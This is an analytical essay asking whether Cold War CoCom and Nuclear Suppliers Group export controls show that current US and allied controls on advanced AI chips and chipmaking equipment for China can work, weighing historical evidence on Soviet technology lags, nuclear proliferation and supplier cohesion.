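# Do Cold War CoCom and Nuclear Suppliers Group controls show that chip export controls can work?

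## The old regimes, today's chip controls and three readings of the comparison

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Some allies have adopted parts of this policy. Analysts who ask whether it can succeed often compare it with two older arrangements. Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has set common conditions for nuclear exports since the 1970s.

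Much of the disagreement is about what "work" means. A control may prevent a country from gaining a capability, delay the country by some years, or only make it use more money, electricity and effort to get the capability. How successful CoCom looks depends on which of these measures is used. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, judge that it clearly failed if its purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military peer, but they find the answer much less clear if the purpose was to preserve a Western lead.

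### How CoCom worked

CoCom grew out of talks among the United States, Britain and France in the late 1940s. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and ended with seventeen, which were most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Each government carried out the joint decisions under its own law, and secrecy made this easier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023), domestic politics might have made a public arrangement impossible for many European allies. The US government disclosed the committee's existence only in 1953. The committee never published its lists, so researchers pieced them together by comparing national ones.

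Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists ran the system from Paris. They kept a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list. Nearly all the arguments were about the industrial list, because it covered dual-use goods, such as computers and jet engines, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agreed not to sell some of these goods to the communist states at all. They could sell others up to a quota, and a third group freely if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

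Every change to the lists needed unanimity, so an item was as hard to release as to ban. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a dispute over five electronic items. Washington was willing to relax controls on the two that Britain cared about, but France wanted the other three settled as well. The Americans refused, and all five stayed under embargo.

CoCom's power over its members' exports came mainly from its exceptions procedure. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked its government to seek a one-time exemption, and delegates considered these requests once a week. A single objection could stop a sale, so every member could veto the others' most sensitive exports. The Congressional Research Service points out that no later regime has given its members this power. The United States used the veto more than any other member. It also requested the most exceptions,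 partly because it led the world in computers. Of the 1,035 exceptions the committee approved in 1978, 500 were American.

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a China Committee, ChinCom, and for some years imposed a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957 and from then on applied the same controls to both countries. After the Soviet collapse they dissolved CoCom. Its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was set up in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. It keeps a common control list but lets each member decide which sales to approve.

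### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The NSG began after India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, built with Canadian and American technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly opened British archives to trace what followed. The United States invited six other suppliers to talks: Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union, whose access to technology CoCom existed to restrict, thus joined this group as a fellow supplier. French officials said at the time that they did not want a CoCom for nuclear technology.

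The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 guidelines set conditions of supply for any buyer without nuclear weapons, whatever its alliances. The buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosive, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, physically protect the material, and get the supplier's consent before passing anything on. Sellers also promised restraint in exporting technology for enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to bomb material.

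The Nuclear Suppliers Group held no full session between September 1977 and March 1991, largely because France would not make supply conditional on inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, and because the Carter administration had turned its attention to reprocessing. The group's 1978 guidelines did not cover dual-use goods, and Pakistan took advantage of this to buy them abroad. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses that can also drive enrichment centrifuges. It had to approach other supplier governments one at a time. Only the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme brought the suppliers back together. In 1992 they adopted a list of controlled dual-use goods and made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of new supply.

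The group has 48 participating governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), including Russia and, since 2004, China. They agree on guidelines by consensus, but each government decides its own licences. When one refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the rest, who are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale themselves. Nobody can veto a particular export or punish a member. McGoldrick wrote in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls* that China planned to sell more reactors to Pakistan, which does not open all its nuclear sites to inspection, on the ground that a 1991 agreement covered them. He thought the sale would plainly break China's commitments and saw little that the other members could do. The United States had itself won an exemption for India in 2008. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) that China would "continue to strictly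 fulfill relevant obligations".

This makes the NSG an awkward precedent for chips. Its members try to prevent one use, nuclear weapons, and a buyer can meet most of their conditions by letting inspectors in. The chip controls are much closer to CoCom, which withheld technology from a rival bloc because it was a rival. The part of the nuclear case that does apply to chips is the long experience of trying to control goods that also have peaceful uses.

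### What the chip rules restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export controls, has built the rules on China in steps. In October 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips, chip design software, and the equipment used to fabricate, test and package chips. In October 2023 it adjusted the performance thresholds because the industry had found ways around them. It also required licences for exports to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries from buying there, and added several dozen technologies and materials to the equipment list. In December 2024 it added 24 more types of equipment, further software tools, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that advanced AI systems need. Many of these rules also bind companies outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control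 over certain goods made abroad with American technology, and the December 2024 step greatly widened that claim. Such extraterritorial controls are powerful because almost every chip factory in the world uses some American tool or design program.

### Denial that worked well enough to copy

CoCom's defenders admit that it leaked. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, call it the longest single case of high-tech export controls in a geopolitical contest, and add that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They also list its failures. Smugglers moved mainframes and supercomputers east. Only the United States controlled re-exports. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling equipment, described in the paperwork as older models and spare parts, and Soviet submarines became quieter. Officials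 and think tanks complained throughout the Cold War that CoCom was not working. If they were wrong about the overall result, similar complaints today are weak evidence that chip controls are failing.

On this account, the embargo was effective because the Soviet Union was weak. CoCom was already in place when transistors transformed telecommunications in the 1950s, so it reinforced a lead that America had from the start. The Soviet Union had little access to foreign engineers and their practical knowledge. It also wasted the technology it stole. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all bid against one another for the same IBM computer, creating shortages at home. Soviet-made computers rarely sold, even elsewhere in the Eastern Bloc.

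Several of these points would explain Soviet backwardness even without an embargo. Galeev and Sastry do not estimate how much of the gap CoCom caused, and they later call its results "mixed even under optimal containment conditions". They must therefore be using "worked" to mean delay rather than prevention. Their advice is similarly modest. They recommend coordinating with other suppliers and building a registry of AI chips, since BIS does not know where exported chips end up.

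In 2026, Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* made a bolder version of the case, proposing a "CoCom 2.0" limited to one sector. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would agree controls on chipmaking equipment and later extend them along the supply chain. The argument rests on what happened with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2023 Washington reached a deal with the Dutch and the Japanese over machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The Netherlands did not extend its licensing to the older models until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime. Those firms now expose each layer of a chip several times on these machines, which produces finer circuits than a single exposure would. A body that changed all its members' rules together would close that kind of gap. Once allied rules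 matched American ones, the United States would also no longer need to impose its own on allied firms, which is what allies resent most.

This argument is persuasive about what went wrong in 2023 and 2024, but it is weaker as history because it borrows CoCom's design without showing that the design slowed the Soviets. It also points to the Battle Act, a 1951 law that threatened to cut off American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. Washington never carried out the threat, and Western Europe later had less reason to fear it. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's whole trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Today's proponents want other inducements, including trade agreements that exchange access to the American market for matching controls, and a bill in Congress that would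 apply American rules to the equipment of allies that refuse.

### Denial that erodes

Lind and Mastanduno, who teach government at Dartmouth College, think the Cold War record supports nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that embargoes expand over decades. Officials begin with a short list of plainly military technology, but because civilian and military industry share the same technology, there is always a reason to add another item. Presidents also use controls to punish bad behaviour unrelated to technology, and legislators compete to look tough. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as *The Economist* remarked, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

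A longer control list is harder to enforce and gives firms more reason to cheat, and one firm's cheating encourages another's. Toshiba turned the Soviets down until it learned that French companies were selling them similar machines. Frustrated by leaks, Washington then applies its rules to its allies' firms. When it extended the sanctions it had imposed over Poland to European firms supplying a Soviet pipeline, European governments told those firms to ignore the order.

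Control lists can shrink as well as grow. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom's embargo list rose from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry can cover a whole class of computers. But CoCom as a whole loosened its controls for much of its life, while the pressure to expand them came mostly from Washington. The allies' veto may have kept the list short. Today's chip controls have no such veto, so the worry about growth is, if anything, stronger for them than it was for CoCom. Some of their recent growth was also meant to fix gaps in earlier rules. BIS widened the rules in October 2023 because companies had got around the first version.

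Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet lag mostly to Soviet planning. Factory managers had quotas to meet and no reason to risk missing them by trying new methods, so stolen technology tended not to spread beyond the factories that received it. China is a far harder target. Its firms compete on world markets and have repeatedly absorbed and improved on foreign technology, for instance in solar panels and batteries. The Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno want Washington to keep the control list short rather than drop the controls, and to avoid coercing allies or founding a new CoCom, which would force governments that would rather hedge to choose a side.

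Galeev and Sastry report that Chinese and American think tanks both draw parallels with CoCom, but that Chinese policy discussion tends to dwell on ChinCom, the punitive embargo that followed China's intervention in Korea. The lesson from ChinCom is different, because it punished a poor country, whereas CoCom was part of a long contest with an acknowledged superpower. ChinCom's extra restrictions were also gone by 1957. Chinese analysts conclude that China should organise better at home. They argue for a "unified national market", in which Beijing would coordinate the provinces and curb local protectionism, and so avoid the self-defeating scramble that hurt Soviet buyers. In April 2026 Beijing also issued regulations that let it forbid companies operating in China from complying with foreign extraterritorial rules that it considers unjustified.

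This rests on the claim that pressure speeds up self-reliance. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may be improving China's technology, pointing to Chinese engineers who write more efficient code for scarce chips and to Huawei's 2023 phone with a Chinese-made processor. That is possible, but the evidence can't settle it. Chinese firms have advanced under the controls, but nobody has observed how far they would have advanced with free access to the best chips and machines. A country can become more inventive under an embargo and still be less advanced than it would have been without one.

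### Deny the machines, sell the chips

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, regards most dual-use controls as relics. He wrote *The End of Export Controls* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, after the Dutch and Japanese had joined the equipment controls in 2023. He objects that American policy treats chipmaking equipment and chips as the same problem. Very few companies make advanced chipmaking equipment, so it is a chokepoint that governments can block, and he thinks that doing so has "set China back years". Chips are made in the billions and are hard to track, and a buyer can often make do with older ones. Chinese manufacturers prefer American chips because they are better. He argues that banning the sale turns all of these manufacturers into customers for China's own chip industry, which then has the revenue and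 the motive to improve.

He supports this with older cases. After the Toshiba affair, the United States tightened controls on its own machine-tool makers, and most went out of business. When it restricted satellite parts, European companies built their own. In the early 2000s, American officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer processors, and China tried harder to make them. The satellite case is the best documented. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005. But that figure measures harm to the seller, and Lewis does not separate the effect of the controls from that of other competition. This is especially a problem for machine tools, because Japanese firms were formidable rivals in the 1980s anyway.

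Lewis's treatment of AI is the least developed part of his argument. He dismisses the fear that China will use advanced chips for AI as a misunderstanding of the technology, and compares it with the failed attempt to stop China from building high-performance computers. But using weaker chips at least raises the cost of AI. One expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that where an American company needs 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train a language model, a Chinese one might need 3,000 or more of the weaker H800s. China may be happy to pay the extra cost. Lewis's stronger point still holds, which is that selling China chipmaking machines lets it make chips for itself, while selling it chips only lets it use them.

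He still supports denying some exports. He would keep the ban on arms sales to China, and he thinks proliferation controls have usefully slowed Iran and North Korea.

### Where the readings part

The three readings agree more about chipmaking equipment than their labels suggest. Lewis and the advocates of a CoCom 2.0 would deny it to China, and even Lind and Mastanduno accept that chokepoint controls work best in the short term, before the target has had time to adapt. The remaining disagreements are over three questions of fact. The first is whether the old controls slowed their targets or the Soviet economy would have fallen behind anyway. The second is whether the supplier states will stay together when their trade with China is worth so much more than their trade with the Soviet bloc ever was. The third is whether the controls on China are holding now, and whether the answer is the same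 for chipmaking machines as for chips.

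## Did the Cold War and nuclear controls slow their targets?

Soviet electronics trailed American electronics for most of the Cold War, and far fewer countries built nuclear weapons than many people once feared. Controls may have helped cause both outcomes, but both could also have happened if the controls hardly mattered. Nobody knows what the Soviet Union, Pakistan or Iraq would have done with free access to foreign technology, so these outcomes alone can't show whether the controls worked. The evidence consists of case histories and a few estimates, often by people with a stake in the answer.

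### How far CoCom held the Soviets back

The economist Philip Hanson, who studied how Soviet industry used Western technology and had the least at stake, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno report both judgements in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Mountain was assessing his own programme, and even he said only that the controls contributed to the lead, so his estimate puts their effect at five years at most.

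In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Its deputy director, John McMahon, said that year that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through Soviet intelligence services. A declassified CIA paper described American chip production technology as the most significant industrial technology the Soviets had acquired since the Second World War. These findings came out while the Reagan administration was campaigning for tougher controls, and they rested on thin evidence. A retired admiral told a congressional subcommittee that the government had only piecemeal evidence of what the Soviet military had obtained, according to a press report of the time, *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*.

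The most precise figures come from the Pentagon. Lind and Mastanduno trace them to a 1985 white paper by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*. The Pentagon relied on the Farewell documents, which came from an engineer in the KGB's technology-collection directorate, and calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

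At the midpoints of those ranges, the Soviets were eleven years behind in 1975, at the Western level of 1964, and five years behind in 1985, at the Western level of 1980. In ten years they had covered sixteen years of Western progress, or anywhere from fourteen to eighteen using the ends of the ranges. An embargo that allowed this leaked badly. But to judge whether it slowed the Soviets, we would have to compare them with a Soviet Union free to buy whatever it liked, not with the West. With that freedom, the Soviets might have caught up by 1985, or they might have bought a great deal of equipment and used it badly.

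The Pentagon's figures are hard to reconcile with Mountain's. He put the lead at two to five years in 1978, but a steady decline between the midpoints of the Pentagon's estimates would put it at about nine years then. If Mountain was right, the lead did not shrink over the next seven years. The two may have measured different things, since a laboratory can make a few good chips long before a factory can make millions. The Pentagon also wanted tighter controls, and losing a large lead to theft strongly supported its case.

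The Soviet technology gap varied widely by field. A 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's. In some areas of computing the gap was as much as fifteen years, while in a few fields, such as chemical warfare, the Soviets led the world. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* projected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American commercial one. It also says that Soviet weapons had probably not demanded much of Soviet computers, because designers tended to avoid the complex systems that depended on them. This was starting to change, but until then CoCom could have delayed Soviet computing by years without weakening the Soviet military very much.

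### Stealing, copying and staying behind

The KGB set up its technology collection arm, Directorate T, in 1963. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were trying to steal foreign technology. The Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley housed some sixty agents seeking chips and chip designs. Agents worked from official "shopping lists", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), one state committee oversaw the spending of scarce hard currency on technology the Soviets could buy legally, and gave the job to the intelligence services when legal means failed. CoCom therefore at least raised the cost of acquiring Western technology.

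The Soviets obtained chips and the equipment to make them. Between 1970 and 1980, companies owned by a smuggler named Bruchhausen bought computer-aided design equipment and photolithographic devices for making integrated circuits. Firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip factory. This suggests that chipmaking equipment is not naturally easy to control. It also suggests that getting the equipment is not enough, since the Soviets got a good deal of it and remained behind.

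Chris Miller explains why in *Chip War*, his history of the semiconductor industry. The Soviet strategy was to acquire Western technology, work out how it was made, and reproduce it. By the time Soviet engineers had copied and equipped a Western-style plant, the technology had moved on. If copying took five years, a new plant would be five years out of date when it opened, and the engineers would have to start again. Miller writes that the strategy "condemned them to backwardness". It might have worked in an industry that changed slowly.

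Hanson found something similar in the Soviet chemical industry, which bought equipment from British exporters. An influx of Western plant was supposed to make the industry self-sufficient, but left it dependent on further imports. Managers were reluctant to use their own judgement. At one plant they made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. The industry's failure to learn even when it could buy openly is good evidence that the Soviet economy was a large part of the problem. However, this is only one industry, and it changed more slowly than the chip industry.

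The embargo and the planned economy probably made each other's effects worse. A firm that buys a machine openly usually gets training, spare parts and repairs with it, while a smuggler mostly delivers just the machine. By pushing the Soviets towards theft, CoCom would have made each round of copying take longer and so increased the lag that came from copying. Soviet factories also learned little from the machines they had, so they needed a continuing supply, which an embargo can interrupt. Theft was risky too, because after the Farewell documents revealed what the KGB was looking for, the United States sometimes let it acquire sabotaged equipment and faulty designs. If the embargo and central planning worked together in this way, nobody can say how many years of the Soviet lag each one caused.

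Miller said in 2024 that even the most effective controls could only "throw sand in the gears" of China's technological effort, meaning they could slow it and raise its cost. His account of the Soviets also suggests that controls would have limited effect on China, because it depends on the Soviets' failure to learn, a weakness Chinese firms do not share.

### What nuclear controls delayed

Many countries have faced nuclear export controls, so analysts can compare them. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) does this for the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the isotope a bomb needs. Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who once advised the State Department on nonproliferation. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, the machine's technical demands, and declassified American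 and British government studies. He also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

Most of the countries in Kemp's study built enrichment facilities largely by themselves, though accounts of the study differ slightly on the number. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen of twenty states that did so without outside help, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 21 programmes and fourteen countries that succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp concluded that technology had been a real barrier until the 1970s and 1980s, but that nearly any state could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign assistance or controllable materials. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its dual-use list in 1992, so if his dating is right,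 the barrier had gone by then.

American officials had early warning of this. Around 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to build centrifuges, partly to see how easily others could do it. According to Kemp, whom the National Security Archive cites, a team of no more than fifteen people mastered the technique within fifteen months. The company judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, but would need foreign help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* notes that this later happened. Pakistan used technology A.Q. Khan had stolen from a Dutch-German-British programme, and Iran had help from Pakistan.

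Kemp's count may overstate the problem. His independent developers include Italy and Sweden, advanced industrial countries that never built a bomb. The states that suppliers worried about were mostly less capable. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and depended on illicit or questionable foreign purchases. Iraq began with an old, unclassified American design in 1987. By early 1988 it was struggling to make the parts and run the test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, and a foreign firm called H+H became one of its most important contacts. The suppliers had not yet agreed on any controls for dual-use goods, so Iraq's case partly shows what happens without them.

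Kemp could answer that these states bought abroad because it was quicker, and that this doesn't prove they could never have succeeded alone. But if foreign help saves a country several years, denying that help delays it by that long. He accepts much of this. According to Jenkins, Kemp thinks that controls force states to develop the machines at home and spend time fixing what goes wrong, and that they can limit access to high-performance designs. He also thinks they can make matters worse for governments that are bad at running research programmes, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's. His evidence is strong against the idea that controls can prevent a determined state from enriching uranium, but much weaker against the idea that they can delay one.

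Gheorghe, a political scientist at Bilkent University, puts more weight on supply. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), she argues that when many suppliers compete for sales, buyers can play them off against one another and negotiate looser conditions on how they use the technology. Great powers can suppress this competition, most easily when one of them dominates and least easily when several are rivals. Her theory predicts that nuclear weapons would spread fastest early in the Cold War, and they did. Seven states acquired them between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. South Africa gave up its weapons in that last period.

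Ten cases are too few to show that suppressing the market caused the decline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and many states that could have built weapons decided they were better off without them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can hardly explain all of the slowdown after 1974, since it did not meet in full session for most of the period that followed. Gheorghe gives the larger role to the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Chip controls don't have the support of both great powers, because one of them is the target.

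The network Khan later ran is the standard example of nuclear controls failing. After using stolen designs for Pakistan's programme, he supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. In *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, Blackford (2005) concludes that countries outside the regime could make advanced nuclear equipment once they had the designs and know-how, and that enforcement was poor even in some countries inside it. Blackford also notes that Iran and Libya nearly acquired production-scale enrichment plants while under international inspection, and that arresting Khan's suppliers did not retrieve the designs.

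Yet Blackford doesn't think the network proves controls useless. If controls had achieved nothing, Iran and Libya could have bought the equipment from established suppliers and would not have needed Khan. Those suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Blackford also sees a bias in the record, because smuggling rings make headlines while a successful control is often just a mid-level official refusing a licence. This is fair, but it can make controls look more effective than they were, since a refused licence may also send the buyer to another seller. The Libyan case is more persuasive, because delay left time for other measures to work. Governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way there, and many people credit this with helping to persuade Libya's leader to disclose the programme.

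Nuclear suppliers could also induce countries to accept inspections by selling them reactors and fuel. *Supply to Deny* argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has obscured how such supply helped nonproliferation. Any restraint that countries showed in return for this trade is not evidence of what denial alone can do.

### From centrifuges to chips

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She defends the comparison against critics who say that the two technologies are too different. Even without a close resemblance, nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But predicting that chip controls will work because nuclear controls did requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

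Some of the works she reviews treat chips as the uranium of AI, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, because the dominance of a few chip companies is temporary and better algorithms can partly make up for missing hardware. This argument overstates how well governments can withhold nuclear material. If Kemp is right, many countries can enrich uranium for themselves, while only one company makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. For now, those machines may be easier to withhold than basic centrifuges. Finished chips, however, are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. And once someone leaks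 a trained AI model, others can copy it without the chips that produced it.

Kemp's pessimism also depends on his observation that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while the abilities of states have grown. A country that improves slowly will eventually be able to build a 1960s centrifuge, which is good enough. But the best chips keep getting better. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the chips of a country five years behind have about a sixth as many transistors as the leader's, and will still have about a sixth in ten years if the lag stays the same. Controls on an improving technology can therefore still matter after the target has matched everything they originally covered. This advantage applies only where the newest chips are needed. If older chips can do a military task, the target faces a fixed standard, much as it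 does with centrifuges.

Chip controls can also tolerate far more leakage than nuclear controls and still be useful, provided that their purpose is to delay China or raise its costs. Even one crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner, so a single successful leak can defeat the whole effort. Computing power is a matter of degree, so a country that wants 100,000 advanced chips and smuggles in 10,000 is still 90,000 short. AI Frontiers allows for one exception, a future superintelligence that gives whoever builds it first a lasting advantage. In that case, a delay of a year or two could decide the outcome, and so could a moderate leak.

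Chips are harder to police than nuclear technology because their civilian market is much larger. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, and enrichment plants are rare enough for inspectors to visit. Businesses everywhere buy advanced chips for ordinary purposes, and a military laboratory can use the same chips. A supplier loses little trade by refusing to sell a centrifuge, but a supplier of chips or chipmaking equipment that refuses to sell to China gives up one of its largest markets.

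## Will the supplier states stay together?

Export controls delay a country or raise its costs only while it can't buy the same thing from someone else. The most important sellers of the most advanced chipmaking equipment are in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and if one of them sells anyway, the other two lose much of what they hoped to gain by refusing. CoCom's members had a similar problem. Their committee lasted 44 years, but they quarrelled constantly over what to sell and sometimes broke the rules.

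### How CoCom's members fell out

In the best-known breach of CoCom's controls, the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold the Soviets milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make submarine propellers. American intelligence noticed the quieter propellers in 1987. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, France defended the earlier sale that had changed Toshiba's mind about selling to the Soviets by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits, that détente had been "in vogue" at the time, and that CoCom "did not work very well". The last argument could justify almost any sale, and each sale weakened CoCom further.

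Washington had helped to create this attitude. In the 1970s it asked for more and more exceptions for its own companies, and the other members followed. The Nixon administration let the American firm Bryant Grinder sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Yet in 1988 Congress punished Japan's Toshiba Machine and the trading company of Norway's Kongsberg by barring most imports from them for three years.

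How much the sale helped Soviet submarines is uncertain. Lind and Mastanduno describe the submarines as harder for NATO to track in one place and as untrackable in another. If the French machines could do the same work, the Soviets might have made quieter propellers without Toshiba.

The dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 was more damaging to the alliance, because this time European governments openly told their firms to ignore American sanctions. Washington had imposed the sanctions after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. Margaret Thatcher, normally Ronald Reagan's closest ally, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The French foreign minister accused Washington of economic warfare against its own allies. The sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

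Still, CoCom lasted another twelve years after the quarrel. The pipeline case shows that allies may refuse an American order when they think their own economies are at stake, but one such refusal doesn't necessarily end cooperation.

It is also probably the better guide to what could go wrong with controls on chipmaking equipment. A milling machine could leave Japan under a false description and then work for years without its maker. Advanced lithography machines need constant servicing by their maker, so a secret sale would be hard to sustain. If the Dutch or the Japanese want to supply China, they will more likely do it openly, under their own laws.

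### Why Wassenaar could not carry the chip controls

Each member of the Wassenaar Arrangement decides for itself whether to sell the goods on the group's common list. This limits the arrangement as a place to agree on chip controls, even though the list includes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

Wassenaar's members also agreed not to direct it against any country. They founded it after the Cold War, when they were mostly worried about states such as Iran and North Korea. Changes to the list need consensus, and Russia is a member. Lind and Mastanduno report that as relations with the West have worsened, Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the information that members share to gather intelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, isn't a member.

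Many allied governments had also written their export laws around Wassenaar and the other standing regimes, so they had little legal authority to control goods those regimes did not list, or to single out one country. Washington therefore negotiated with a few governments separately.

### Fewer suppliers, with more to lose

The argument for optimism is that the United States now needs far fewer partners. CoCom eventually had seventeen members because many industrial countries could make the machine tools, computers and telecommunications equipment on its lists. The production of chipmaking equipment is much more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and most of the other leading equipment companies are American or Japanese, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. An agreement among the American, Dutch and Japanese governments can therefore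 cover much of this equipment.

A small group is easier to assemble, but each member has more power in it. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating, China could regain access to a whole stage of chipmaking for which it has no equal substitute, whereas the Soviets would have gained only one more supplier if one of several European toolmakers had left CoCom. The Dutch government can therefore bargain much harder than a typical CoCom member could. Other countries also matter once controls go beyond the main machines. Japan balked when Washington wanted to restrict chipmaking chemicals, a major Japanese export.

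The allies also have less reason to agree about the danger. CoCom's members belonged to military alliances directed at the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin and Cuba kept them aware that war was possible. Today the United States regards China as its main rival, and Japan has a territorial dispute with China. South Korea and Taiwan fear China but also fear provoking it. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat. Lind and Mastanduno think European concern about China comes largely from its support for Russia in Ukraine. That concern could fade if the war ends, or grow if China gives Russia more help.

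Trade divides the suppliers more than it did in the Cold War. The chairman of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." Washington partly accepted this argument and gave SK Hynix, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC waivers to keep supplying their own factories in China with restricted technology below the most advanced level. The waivers helped keep the coalition together but weakened the embargo.

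China can also punish countries that join the controls. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It warned South Korea not to send American military contractors equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths. Under China's April 2026 regulations, a toolmaker with staff and customers in China could break Chinese law by following American extraterritorial rules.

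This pressure seems to have worked on the United States too. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip and of American chip design software. By August it had reversed both restrictions, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. The Soviet Union never had equivalent leverage over American industry. Allies that see Washington trade away its own controls have less reason to accept permanent losses to support American policy.

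### What the 2023 agreement achieved

Even so, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict some chipmaking equipment. This was a considerable success for American diplomacy, although it took pressure. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress", with the threat of American extraterritorial controls in the background. Japan avoided naming China in its rules, and European governments also prefer controls that don't single out a country.

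The agreement also came late. The American announcement in October 2022 gave Chinese firms warning, and they stockpiled DUV machines, chemicals and other supplies before the allies acted. When American officials objected that ASML was filling Chinese orders for DUV machines, the Dutch government said it would not get involved.

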